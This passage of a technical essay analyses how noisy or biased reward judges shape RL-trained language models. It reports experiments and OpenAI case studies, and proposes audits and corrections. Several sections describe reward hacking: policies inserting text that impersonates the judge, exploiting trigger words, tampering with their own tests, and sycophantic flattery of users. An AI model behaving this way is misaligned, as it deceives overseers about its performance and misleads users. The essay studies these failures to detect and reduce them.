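| n | KL in nats | Quality gain, no random error | Quality gain, with random error | Flattery, with random error |
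|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 18% |

To estimate the flattery rate, the developer first needs the winner's typical score. The best of 100 scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, which is 3.5 points for this judge. At x points above average, the odds that a response is flattering are higher than usual by a factor of

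exp[(bx − b²/2) / (1 + σ²)],

where σ² is now the variance of all the random error, fresh and persistent. For x = 3.5 this is about 1.7, which raises flattery from 10% to roughly 16%.

The winner's expected quality is about x/(1 + σ²) points above average, so the log-odds of flattery again rise by about b for each point of quality. In this respect, the best of 100 samples resembles the tilted optimum at β = 0.56.

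Random error weakens selection for both quality and flattery. Without it, the highest-scoring of 100 responses would be 2.5 points better than average and flattering about 19% of the time. An error of 1 point cuts both the quality gain and the rise in the log-odds of flattery by about 29%. A developer who averages several scores for each response, to reduce random error that changes from one scoring to the next, will therefore get responses that are better but also slightly more flattering.

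In the running example, n would have to exceed 10,000 before flattery reached 20%. Compute and the judge's behaviour at extreme scores are likely to limit n first. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 takes ten times as much compute and adds only half a point of quality.

Best-of-n also has a limit that holds for any judge. The winner can have a trait only if at least one of the n draws has it, and the probability of that is

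1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ,

which is never more than n·p₀. No kind of response can therefore become more than n times as frequent. With 100 samples, the one-in-a-million response that took over the policy at β = 0.25 can't exceed 0.01%, however much the judge overscores it.

For common traits, the limit gives little protection. Flattery that starts in 10% of responses could reach 57% at n = 8 and almost 100% at n = 100 if the judge always preferred it. The largest n that guarantees less than 20% with any judge is 2, which allows at most 19%. The limit also applies to only one round of selection. If a developer fine-tunes the policy to reproduce the winners and then samples again, two rounds at n = 16 can make a rare response up to 256 times as frequent.

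## Comparing the calculation with controlled training runs

If the calculation is right, random errors should mostly slow training down, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger should change what it learns. Researchers can test this on problems with known answers by adding errors of a chosen kind to an accurate checker's verdicts and tracking the policy's true accuracy as it trains. Most of these experiments use mathematics or programming, so they test the predictions for right-or-wrong rewards more directly than those for flattery.

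### Random errors that slow learning

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped unit-test verdicts at random. Training used no KL penalty and made two passes over 10,239 problems in 1,410 steps, with eight programs per problem. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs. J is Youden's index, the share of correct programs that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong programs that it accepts.

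| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning in every case. The theory also predicts that, without a KL penalty, every run with a positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy, but these runs did not. Their gains were roughly proportional to J, at 73% of the clean gain for J = 0.7 and about 31% on average for J = 0.3. The runs lasted 1,410 steps, which is too short to tell whether those with a lower J were learning more slowly or had a permanently lower maximum accuracy.

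At J = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues link this to the last stage of learning, but their formulas predict the opposite there, because false rejections slow that stage. The start of training offers a better explanation. For a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, the checker with false rejections accepts only 4% of programs, while the one with false acceptances accepts 74%. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a rare acceptance gets a larger advantage. In groups of eight, a correct program's advantage over a wrong one averages 0.75 with the false rejections and 0.60 with the false acceptances.

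Models trained on mathematics have learned despite far more noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which reduces J to 0.2. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. The model kept 95% of the gain from correct rewards, at a lower J than the one at which the programming model lost more than half of its gain. With the rewards flipped for half of the questions, where J is zero, the model failed to learn.

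One possible reason is that the flips covered whole questions. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much this matters. They trained two models to write short Python programs, each scored by three unit tests. They flipped 10% of the test results but varied which results flipped together. The table shows the best validation reward in each case, where 1 means every program passes every test.

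| What flips together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Nothing (each result flips on its own) | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while errors that differed between programs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most conditions had only one or two runs, but both models showed the same pattern.

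Flipping every result in a group reverses every standardized score. If this happens with probability p, the average update is the clean update multiplied by 1 − 2p, so 10% noise shrinks the average update by 20% without changing its direction. Errors that differ between programs have the same effect on the average reward, but they also change how the programs rank within the group. If all eight programs in a group are correct, flipping the whole group leaves the scores equal, so the policy learns nothing from it. If each program instead has its own 10% chance of a flip, 57% of such groups contain at least one error. If only one program is wrongly failed, it gets a standardized score of −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight. These updates cancel out on average, but they become common late in training, when most programs are correct.

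With whole-group flips, Qwen3-8B stayed within 1 point of the clean result up to a noise rate of 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. It did much worse from 40% onwards. These estimates come from three to six runs, and the 95% interval at 20% noise extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues didn't corrupt the penalty for responses without a code block, so the model had some accurate feedback at every noise rate. They redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so the experiment tests fresh noise rather than persistent error.

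### Random errors that did lasting harm

Scores fell much more in other runs. Gupta and Joshi report that independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Cai and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, found damage outside the training task. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training with uncorrected noise.

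When training is limited, slower learning can lower a policy's final performance. If learning is five times slower at J = 0.2, a run with a fixed number of steps stops long before it has caught up. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes over the data, so some of the performance losses they found might have shrunk with more training.

The permanent loss that El Mansouri and colleagues derive for a KL penalty is large only when the penalty is strong. In the earlier example, the policy starts at 20% correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. At β = 1, their formula gives a final accuracy of 51% with this checker and 68% with a perfect one. At β = 0.04, it gives almost 100% with either. So for errors of this size, a typical small penalty can't explain a loss of 30 points.

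Clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change a response's probability, explains some of the rest. El Mansouri and colleagues trained without it, and when they restored it in a short test, accuracy under noise rose by about 6 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. Noise makes individual updates more erratic, so limiting their size probably matters more than it does with a clean reward.

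The choice of model may matter most. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the theory predicts no systematic gain. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. Clipping may strengthen patterns already present in Qwen's output, such as reasoning in code, or the model may already have been trained on the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for only 3.8%.

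Prior exposure is probably not the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared mathematical and logical tasks and found that models tolerated bad rewards on tasks they were already good at, including tasks without signs of contamination. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the training set with the model's most common wrong answer in 96 attempts. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the answers were wrong. Llama models tended to earn high training rewards but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had learned the wrong answers.

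The high tolerance for noise that Lv and colleagues found may therefore be due as much to Qwen's earlier training as to noise being harmless. The same doubt applies to much of the field, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

Persistent errors on particular problems should do limited harm, because a policy can't apply what it learns from them to other problems. The experiments mostly support this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, faulty unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and wrongly accepted solutions did not become more common over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys can do more damage. In a study by Zhu and Kang, cited by Gupta and Joshi, the wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10%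 of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random errors with errors that depend on what the policy writes, using the same task and models. The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Software can generate endless new sums like this, so the models never saw the same one twice. The main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Each was trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 questions per step and four responses per question.

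Egashira and colleagues sort the runs into four outcomes:

- **Ideal:** the checker stays accurate throughout, and the policy learns the task.
- **Delay:** true accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends close to it.
- **Plateau:** true accuracy rises, then levels off well below the ideal run.
- **Collapse:** true accuracy eventually falls, often to almost nothing.

The table gives each trained model's accuracy on 500 new sums. Before training, Qwen answered 20.6% correctly and OLMo 16.2%.

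| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that don't use that layout | 85.1% | 84.6% |
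| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points. OLMo's score fell by 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers, more than twice the drop when the checker accepted half of its wrong answers. In the runs by Rad and colleagues, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. But their model never solved more than about a fifth of its problems, while OLMo reached the late stage in which false rejections slow learning. This slowdown should be small in groups of four, so it may not fully explain why the results differ.

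Systematic rejections mostly caused delay, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common formula layout, the models stopped using the layout and then learned arithmetic almost as well as before. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words until the language-detection software misclassified the response. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay.

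Learning stalled when the checker accepted near misses. By about step 50, the models had learned to get close, so the checker accepted almost every wrong answer and nearly all the responses in a group earned the same reward. Rewarding "Certainly" had a similar result. The models opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, but the reward did little to improve them further. Qwen learned less than its 64.3% suggests, because the untrained model already reached 53.3% when the researchers lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6.

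Rewarding "python" caused a collapse because the models began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output with an arbitrary number in it. The checker rewarded these responses whatever the number was, and the models lost the ability to do the sums. Even with 16 attempts per question, the trained Qwen model found the correct answer only 4% of the time, compared with 86% for the untrained model.

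The pattern held in further tests. Repeating the main runs with three random seeds changed the accuracies somewhat but not the outcomes. Two other training algorithms gave similar results, as did a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But with one of those algorithms, a run on near misses levelled off for 200 steps and then began to decline, so a plateau isn't always stable.

### Predicting which triggers take over

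To find out why one word causes a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues did about 60 more training runs on OLMo, each rewarding a different three-word phrase. Before training, they measured how often each phrase appeared and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. For the second measurement, they standardized each response's true score within its group, as GRPO does, and averaged the results over the responses with the phrase. They call this average the *conditional advantage*, and it is positive if responses with the phrase tend to be correct more often than others.

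The table shows four of the phrases. Its last column is a calculation of the accuracy at the tilted optimum as β approaches zero.

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training | Accuracy at the tilted optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | 64% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | 81% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | 76% |
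| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | 59% |

At a β close to zero, the optimum removes every response that scores 0 and keeps the others in their original proportions. The remaining responses are the correct answers, which were 16.2% of the original responses, and the wrong answers that contain the phrase. If all questions are alike, wrong answers containing "reason step by" were about 11.3% of the original responses, so the optimum has an accuracy of 16.2/(16.2 + 11.3) = 59%.

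This calculation is roughly right for the two phrases with a positive conditional advantage, which both led to plateaus, but it does not predict the collapse. Correct answers and wrong answers with the phrase earn the same reward, so only the KL penalty keeps them in proportion, and a tiny penalty does this very weakly. Which kind of answer the policy favors then depends on the course of training. The same thing happened to the models that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues trained to output 1 or 2.

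The starting frequency and the conditional advantage indicate how that competition will go. A common phrase gets large updates from the first step, because many responses contain it and they always earn the reward. If those responses are usually worse than average, training makes them more common before the model has learned the task. This happened with "reason step by", and OLMo ended up repeating the prompt without answering it. A rare phrase spreads more slowly. By the time it could become common, the model may already be solving most sums, so the phrase brings little extra reward. Since "let me verify" appeared mostly in wrong answers, learning the arithmetic also made it rarer, and the run ended close to the ideal one.

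A rare phrase with a positive conditional advantage can still spread, because it becomes more common as the model learns to answer correctly. For example, "Add the first" is a natural part of a worked sum. Once nearly every response contains the phrase, the checker accepts all of them and learning stops.

The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict any of these results. The checker that rewarded "reason step by" initially accepted every correct answer and only about 13% of wrong ones, which gave it a J of 0.87. OLMo ended at 2% with that checker. It ended at 87% with a checker that accepted a random half of wrong answers, even though that checker had a J of only 0.5.

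The optimum does correctly predict what happens when a trigger works only some of the time. If the checker accepts "python" responses 80% of the time, a wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.8 on average, while a correct answer still earns 1. The two no longer tie, so at a small β the optimal policy should favor correct answers. In the 80% runs, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't adopt the trigger and learned almost as fast as with an accurate checker.

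### Why a smaller error region did more harm

Egashira and colleagues also cut the range of accepted near misses in half. In one run, the checker accepted near misses only if they were too high, and in another only if they were too low. Both versions accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the original checker, which allowed errors in both directions, but the trained models were less accurate, especially OLMo.

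This is probably because a symmetric range still rewards aiming at the true value. Suppose a model's answers scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 3% of the true value. If the checker accepts anything within 10% on either side, a model that aims at the true value earns the reward almost every time. If the checker accepts only answers between the true value and 10% above it, aiming at the true value earns the reward half the time and aiming 5% too high earns it 90% of the time, so the model learns to overestimate.

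Training with a symmetric range can still reduce accuracy. Egashira and colleagues repeated the near-miss test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy fell during training unless they narrowed the range to 0.01% of the true value. They suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding those answers didn't push it to improve.

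### Policies trained against language-model judges

Real judges have errors that nobody chose in advance, and policies have learned to exploit them in many experiments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A fixed judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, assessed each solution eight times without access to the correct answer, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. Averaging the verdicts removes much of the fresh noise but none of the persistent error.

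The judge's reward kept rising during training, but accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. A policy trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The judge-trained policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, to sound authoritative, and to declare that a problem was flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of responses when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all at 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

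In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a single policy learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried. This happened sooner when the judge was asked to compare two solutions, and also when the judge was weaker. All of these experiments were on mathematics, with a judge from the same model family as the policy, so they don't establish that every judge fails this way.

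When a second player, also trained, criticized each solution before the judge saw it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady. The researchers had to limit the length of the criticisms because the critic otherwise exploited the judge's preference for long texts and won almost every time.

A more accurate judge can avoid much of the damage. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B reached a validation reward of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its validation reward peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognized over 90% of passing results, but the smaller one also marked more failures as passes. Each judge was used in only one run, and the experiment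 doesn't show what the policy exploited.

Gupta and Joshi also describe a study by Wang and colleagues that gave judges eight known biases. Policies learned to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 steps, so a developer who stopped at step 60 would have seen no sign of exploitation. The biases less closely connected to the task took longer to exploit.

### Where the optimum is a poor forecast

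The tilted optimum leaves out *exploration*, the chance that the policy tries a behaviour often enough to learn from it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word had no effect on it. Results also depend heavily on the random seed. In a mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, ten runs against the same judge differed only in their seeds, and five of them collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

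Models can also pick up the behaviour from training before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues, in another study from the survey, tested models that could tamper with their own tests. Two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also trained six models on examples of which only 1.2% contained tampering, then applied reinforcement learning. Two of the six began to tamper within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

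Finite training makes the optimum a less accurate prediction of the trained policy, which can turn out worse or better. A run may end before useful learning has caught up, as with OLMo and its rejected correct answers, or before a harmful habit has spread. The optimum also doesn't account for the order in which a policy learns things. The phrase "Reason step by" took over because it spread before OLMo had learned to add.

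A judge's error rate changes as the policy moves, even if the judge stays the same. In the near-miss experiment, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepted rose to nearly 100%, which reduced J from a high value to almost zero. Such changes undermine predictions based on samples from the reference policy, but they don't contradict the derivation of the optimum, which depends on the judge's score for every possible response. A developer who measures flattery on those samples can predict what happens to flattery, but the samples may not include comments that impersonate the judge.

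None of these experiments directly tests the size of the shift that the b/β rule predicts. Rad and colleagues set β to zero, Egashira and colleagues list no KL coefficient among their settings, and Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm. A direct test would train the same model with a judge of known bias at several values of β, then compare the trait's log-odds at the end of each run.

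## Tracing and reducing a bias that training has amplified

In controlled experiments, researchers know the judge's bias because they put it there. A developer who notices an odd habit in a finished model has to trace it back to the reward that produced it. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases, one involving a harmless verbal habit and the other sycophancy.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

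After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to add those words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

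The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that the words were concentrated in one setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for the "Nerdy" one included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions, which made the mentions about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

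That ratio alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because a prompt that asks for playfulness could make any model mention goblins more often. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

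The comparison holds the task fixed, so differences between tasks can't explain the result. But outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. The percentage also measures only how often the reward favored goblins across datasets, not by how much. OpenAI gives neither the average score difference nor the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring goblins, and coin flips would produce at least 16 out of 21 only 1.3% of the time.

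OpenAI then tracked the two words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

The habit also appeared in later models. Developers often reuse a model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did.

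### What the b/β rule explains about the goblins

The b/β rule explains how a slight preference could be enough. A rise of 175% multiplies a rare word's odds by 2.75, which adds 1.01 to its log-odds. If the reward caused the whole rise, b was about equal to β. At β = 0.02, that is a preference of 0.02 points, which would take about 39,000 matched pairs to detect if the judge's error is 1 point. (OpenAI's account doesn't mention a KL coefficient, so this is an illustration and not an estimate.)

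The rule can't explain why goblins also appear outside the Nerdy setting. The derivation of the tilted optimum treats each prompt separately, so a reward that applies only under the Nerdy prompt doesn't change the best policy for any other prompt. In a real network, training on one prompt can also change the responses to others.

Imagine a network so inflexible that it can only shift the log-odds of "goblin" by the same amount on every prompt. Goblins earn b extra points under the Nerdy prompt, while the KL penalty applies everywhere. For a rare word, setting the slope of the objective to zero gives

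shift = (b/β) × (share of goblin mentions that occur under the rewarded prompt).

If that share was two-thirds in training, as in ChatGPT's traffic, and b/β was 1.5, an inflexible network would make goblins 2.7 times as common in every setting. A network that could adjust to each prompt separately would make them 4.5 times as common under Nerdy and leave them unchanged elsewhere. OpenAI's nearly equal proportional rises look more like the inflexible network's, at least for this habit.

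Reusing a model's outputs as training data changes the next model's starting point. If the new reference policy has learned from examples full of the word "goblin", its log-odds of using the word already include the earlier shift, and another stage with the same reward adds b/β again. Removing the reward sets b to zero, but the rule then predicts that the word will stay as common as it is in the reference policy, because the KL penalty also penalizes any decline.

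A developer therefore has to clean the data as well as the reward. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins. Khalifa and colleagues tested filtering under more controlled conditions, in a study where models learned from a few bad examples to tamper with tests. Gupta and Joshi report that selecting the examples by true reward, rather than the reward inflated by tampering, removed the inherited habit.

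### The change of weights in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A biased reward has the same effect whether it comes from people or an AI judge.

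A model can become more sycophantic in this way even if none of its rewards becomes more biased. When the total reward is a weighted sum, so is its bias:

b = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂.

Suppose the primary reward scores flattery 0.2 points too low, and user ratings score it 0.5 points too high. The table covers the case where flattery starts at 10% and β is 0.1.

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on user ratings | Total bias | Flattery after training |
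|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.20 | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.06 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.08 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.22 | 50% |

The bias changes sign when user ratings reach 29% of the weight.

Each change in the update had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own. Small shifts in log-odds are easy to miss one at a time. If three changes each add 0.3 to the log-odds of flattery, any one of them raises its rate from 10% to 13%, but all three together raise it to 21%. Detecting the smaller rise with 80% probability takes about 1,800 responses from each model.

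OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its general evaluations looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new model. But those tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used, so they probably shared its bias. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

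OpenAI's account omits the weights, how strongly user ratings favored agreement, and how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update. The company calls its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it against the formula.

### Auditing a trained model

These cases suggest an audit that a developer can run on any trained model, starting with a list of traits that have become more common. The developer can find candidates before anyone complains by counting words and phrases in successive models' responses to the same prompts. The prompts must be the same because a change in how people use a model can look like a change in the model. When OpenAI retired Nerdy, creature words became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking's traffic only because people were using the model differently.

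The developer should rank the candidates by their change in log-odds. A phrase that rises from 0.01% to 0.1% of responses gains 2.3, while flattery that rises from 10% to 27% gains 1.2.

For each suspicious trait, the developer then returns to the training logs. In GRPO training, every group that contains responses both with and without the trait offers a comparison. The developer averages over those groups

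mean score with the trait − mean score without it,

separately for each reward signal. In the running example, a run of 61,440 responses in groups of eight contains about 4,400 such groups, which is enough to measure the difference to within about 0.02 points. If flattery started at 0.1%, only about 60 groups would contain it at first. The standard error would be about 0.2 points, so a bias of 0.3 would be hard to see until the trait had spread.

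A positive difference shows that the reward encouraged the trait. Matched pairs, like those used to measure a judge before training, then show how much of the difference comes from bias.

Next, the developer checks when the trait became more common and whether it also became more common on prompts where the suspected reward didn't apply. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked traits this way in the planted-bias experiment mentioned earlier. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and health questions. One judge gave an ordinary score, and a second added 0.5 points if it detected a chosen trait, such as self-praise or particular words. They defined reward hacking as beginning when both the average bonus and the trait's frequency among high-scoring responses passed set thresholds.

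In five of the six runs where the policy exploited the bias, the trait's frequency then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. A developer who checked every few hundred steps could miss most of the rise. Wang and colleagues used the first 60 steps to measure how closely each bias was related to the task. On the instruction data, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began only at step 478. The favored words were slightly more common in successful responses, and exploitation began at step 116.

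General benchmarks can miss the damage. The policy that learned to praise itself on the instruction data scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, down from 31.7 before training. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, it scored 10.5, while a policy trained without the bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge was also biased toward the new style.

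In an ordinary run, the developer has no clean score to compare with. Wang and colleagues also built an auditing agent, a language model that sees only the prompts, responses and total scores in the training log. Gupta and Joshi report that it flagged all six hacked runs.

The last step is a comparison run without the suspected reward. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports one.

### Averaging several judges

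A developer who finds a bias in one judge may try averaging its scores with those of others. If the errors of k judges each have variance σ², and each pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, the average has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

The same number of judges with independent errors would have a variance of σ²/k. The panel is therefore worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges, or effective votes. Adding judges can never raise this above 1/ρ.

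Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, made the measurement behind the earlier figure of nine models that carried about as much information as two. The models came from seven families. Each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority of 100 human labels served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

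9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

Five judges already provided 1.96, and the ceiling was about 2.6. Nine judges provided 1.99 in a test where the models chose the better of two responses, which is closer to what a training judge does.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating each one's pattern of errors, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

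Averaging nine judges with 2.18 effective votes reduces a persistent error of 1 point to 0.68 points, but a bias of 0.3 points that all nine share stays at 0.3. Under GRPO, averaging can strengthen the shared bias, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. As random error shrinks, that standard deviation falls from 1.41 to 1.21, so the bias after division rises from 0.21 to 0.25.

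Kohli's judges shared a directional error. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. In about half of those mistakes, the judges labeled a pair a contradiction when people had not, although contradiction was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all pairs.

Averaging helps with biases that differ between judges, and a developer who has measured those biases can weight the judges so that they cancel. If one judge overscores flattery by 0.3 points and another underscores it by 0.1, giving the second judge three times the weight removes the bias. This works only for traits the developer has measured. Gupta and Joshi cover two studies of combining correlated judges, including Kohli's, and neither study tested the combined scores in reinforcement learning.

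### Subtracting the bias from the reward

A more direct remedy is to subtract points from responses with the trait. Shapira and colleagues calculate how many points to subtract so that training doesn't make agreement with users' false beliefs more common. Among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the tilted optimum. That policy is itself a tilted optimum, for a reward that deducts

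λ = β ln(m₁/m₀)

from each response that agrees, where m₁ and m₀ are again the average weights of responses with and without the trait. If the result is negative, λ is zero, because training would already make agreement rarer.

The deduction multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β), which makes it equal to m₀, so the trait keeps its original frequency. The deduction doesn't change the ratios between responses' probabilities within each group, and the policy still learns to prefer better responses. When quality has the same distribution in both groups and the judge overscores every response with the trait by b, λ equals b.

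In the earlier example with three responses and β = 0.5, the bias is 0.3 points, but holding flattery at 10% takes a deduction λ of 0.54 points. Deducting 0.3 would let flattery rise to 15%, the same rate that training with an accurate judge would produce. A developer has little reason to want any rise in agreement with false beliefs, but for traits that can improve a response, such as worked examples, deducting the measured bias makes more sense.

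A constant deduction works badly when the bias varies from response to response. In the earlier case where the judge adds 5 points to 6% of flattering responses, the deduction λ is 2.3 points at β = 1. Flattery stays at 10% of all responses, but the share of flattering responses that the judge overscores grows from 6% to 90%.

Shapira and colleagues also propose a single λ for all prompts with a false belief, because separate values would take a lot of computation and might not suit new prompts. The single value controls only the average rate of agreement. Suppose, as before, that the reward favors agreement by 0.3 points on 35% of prompts and disfavors it by 0.3 on the rest, with β = 0.1. A deduction of about 0.17 keeps agreement at 10% overall, but agreement still rises to 28% on the prompts where the reward favors it.

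The method also needs a reliable detector for the trait during training. For goblins, a word list is almost enough, though OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Agreement is harder to detect because a response can endorse a belief by leaving something out. Suppose a detector catches four-fifths of flattery but always misses the same subtle kind. In the running example at β = 0.1, a deduction of 0.3 points holds back only the detected flattery. Total flattery rises from 10% to 35%, while the detected rate falls from 8% to 6%.

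Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

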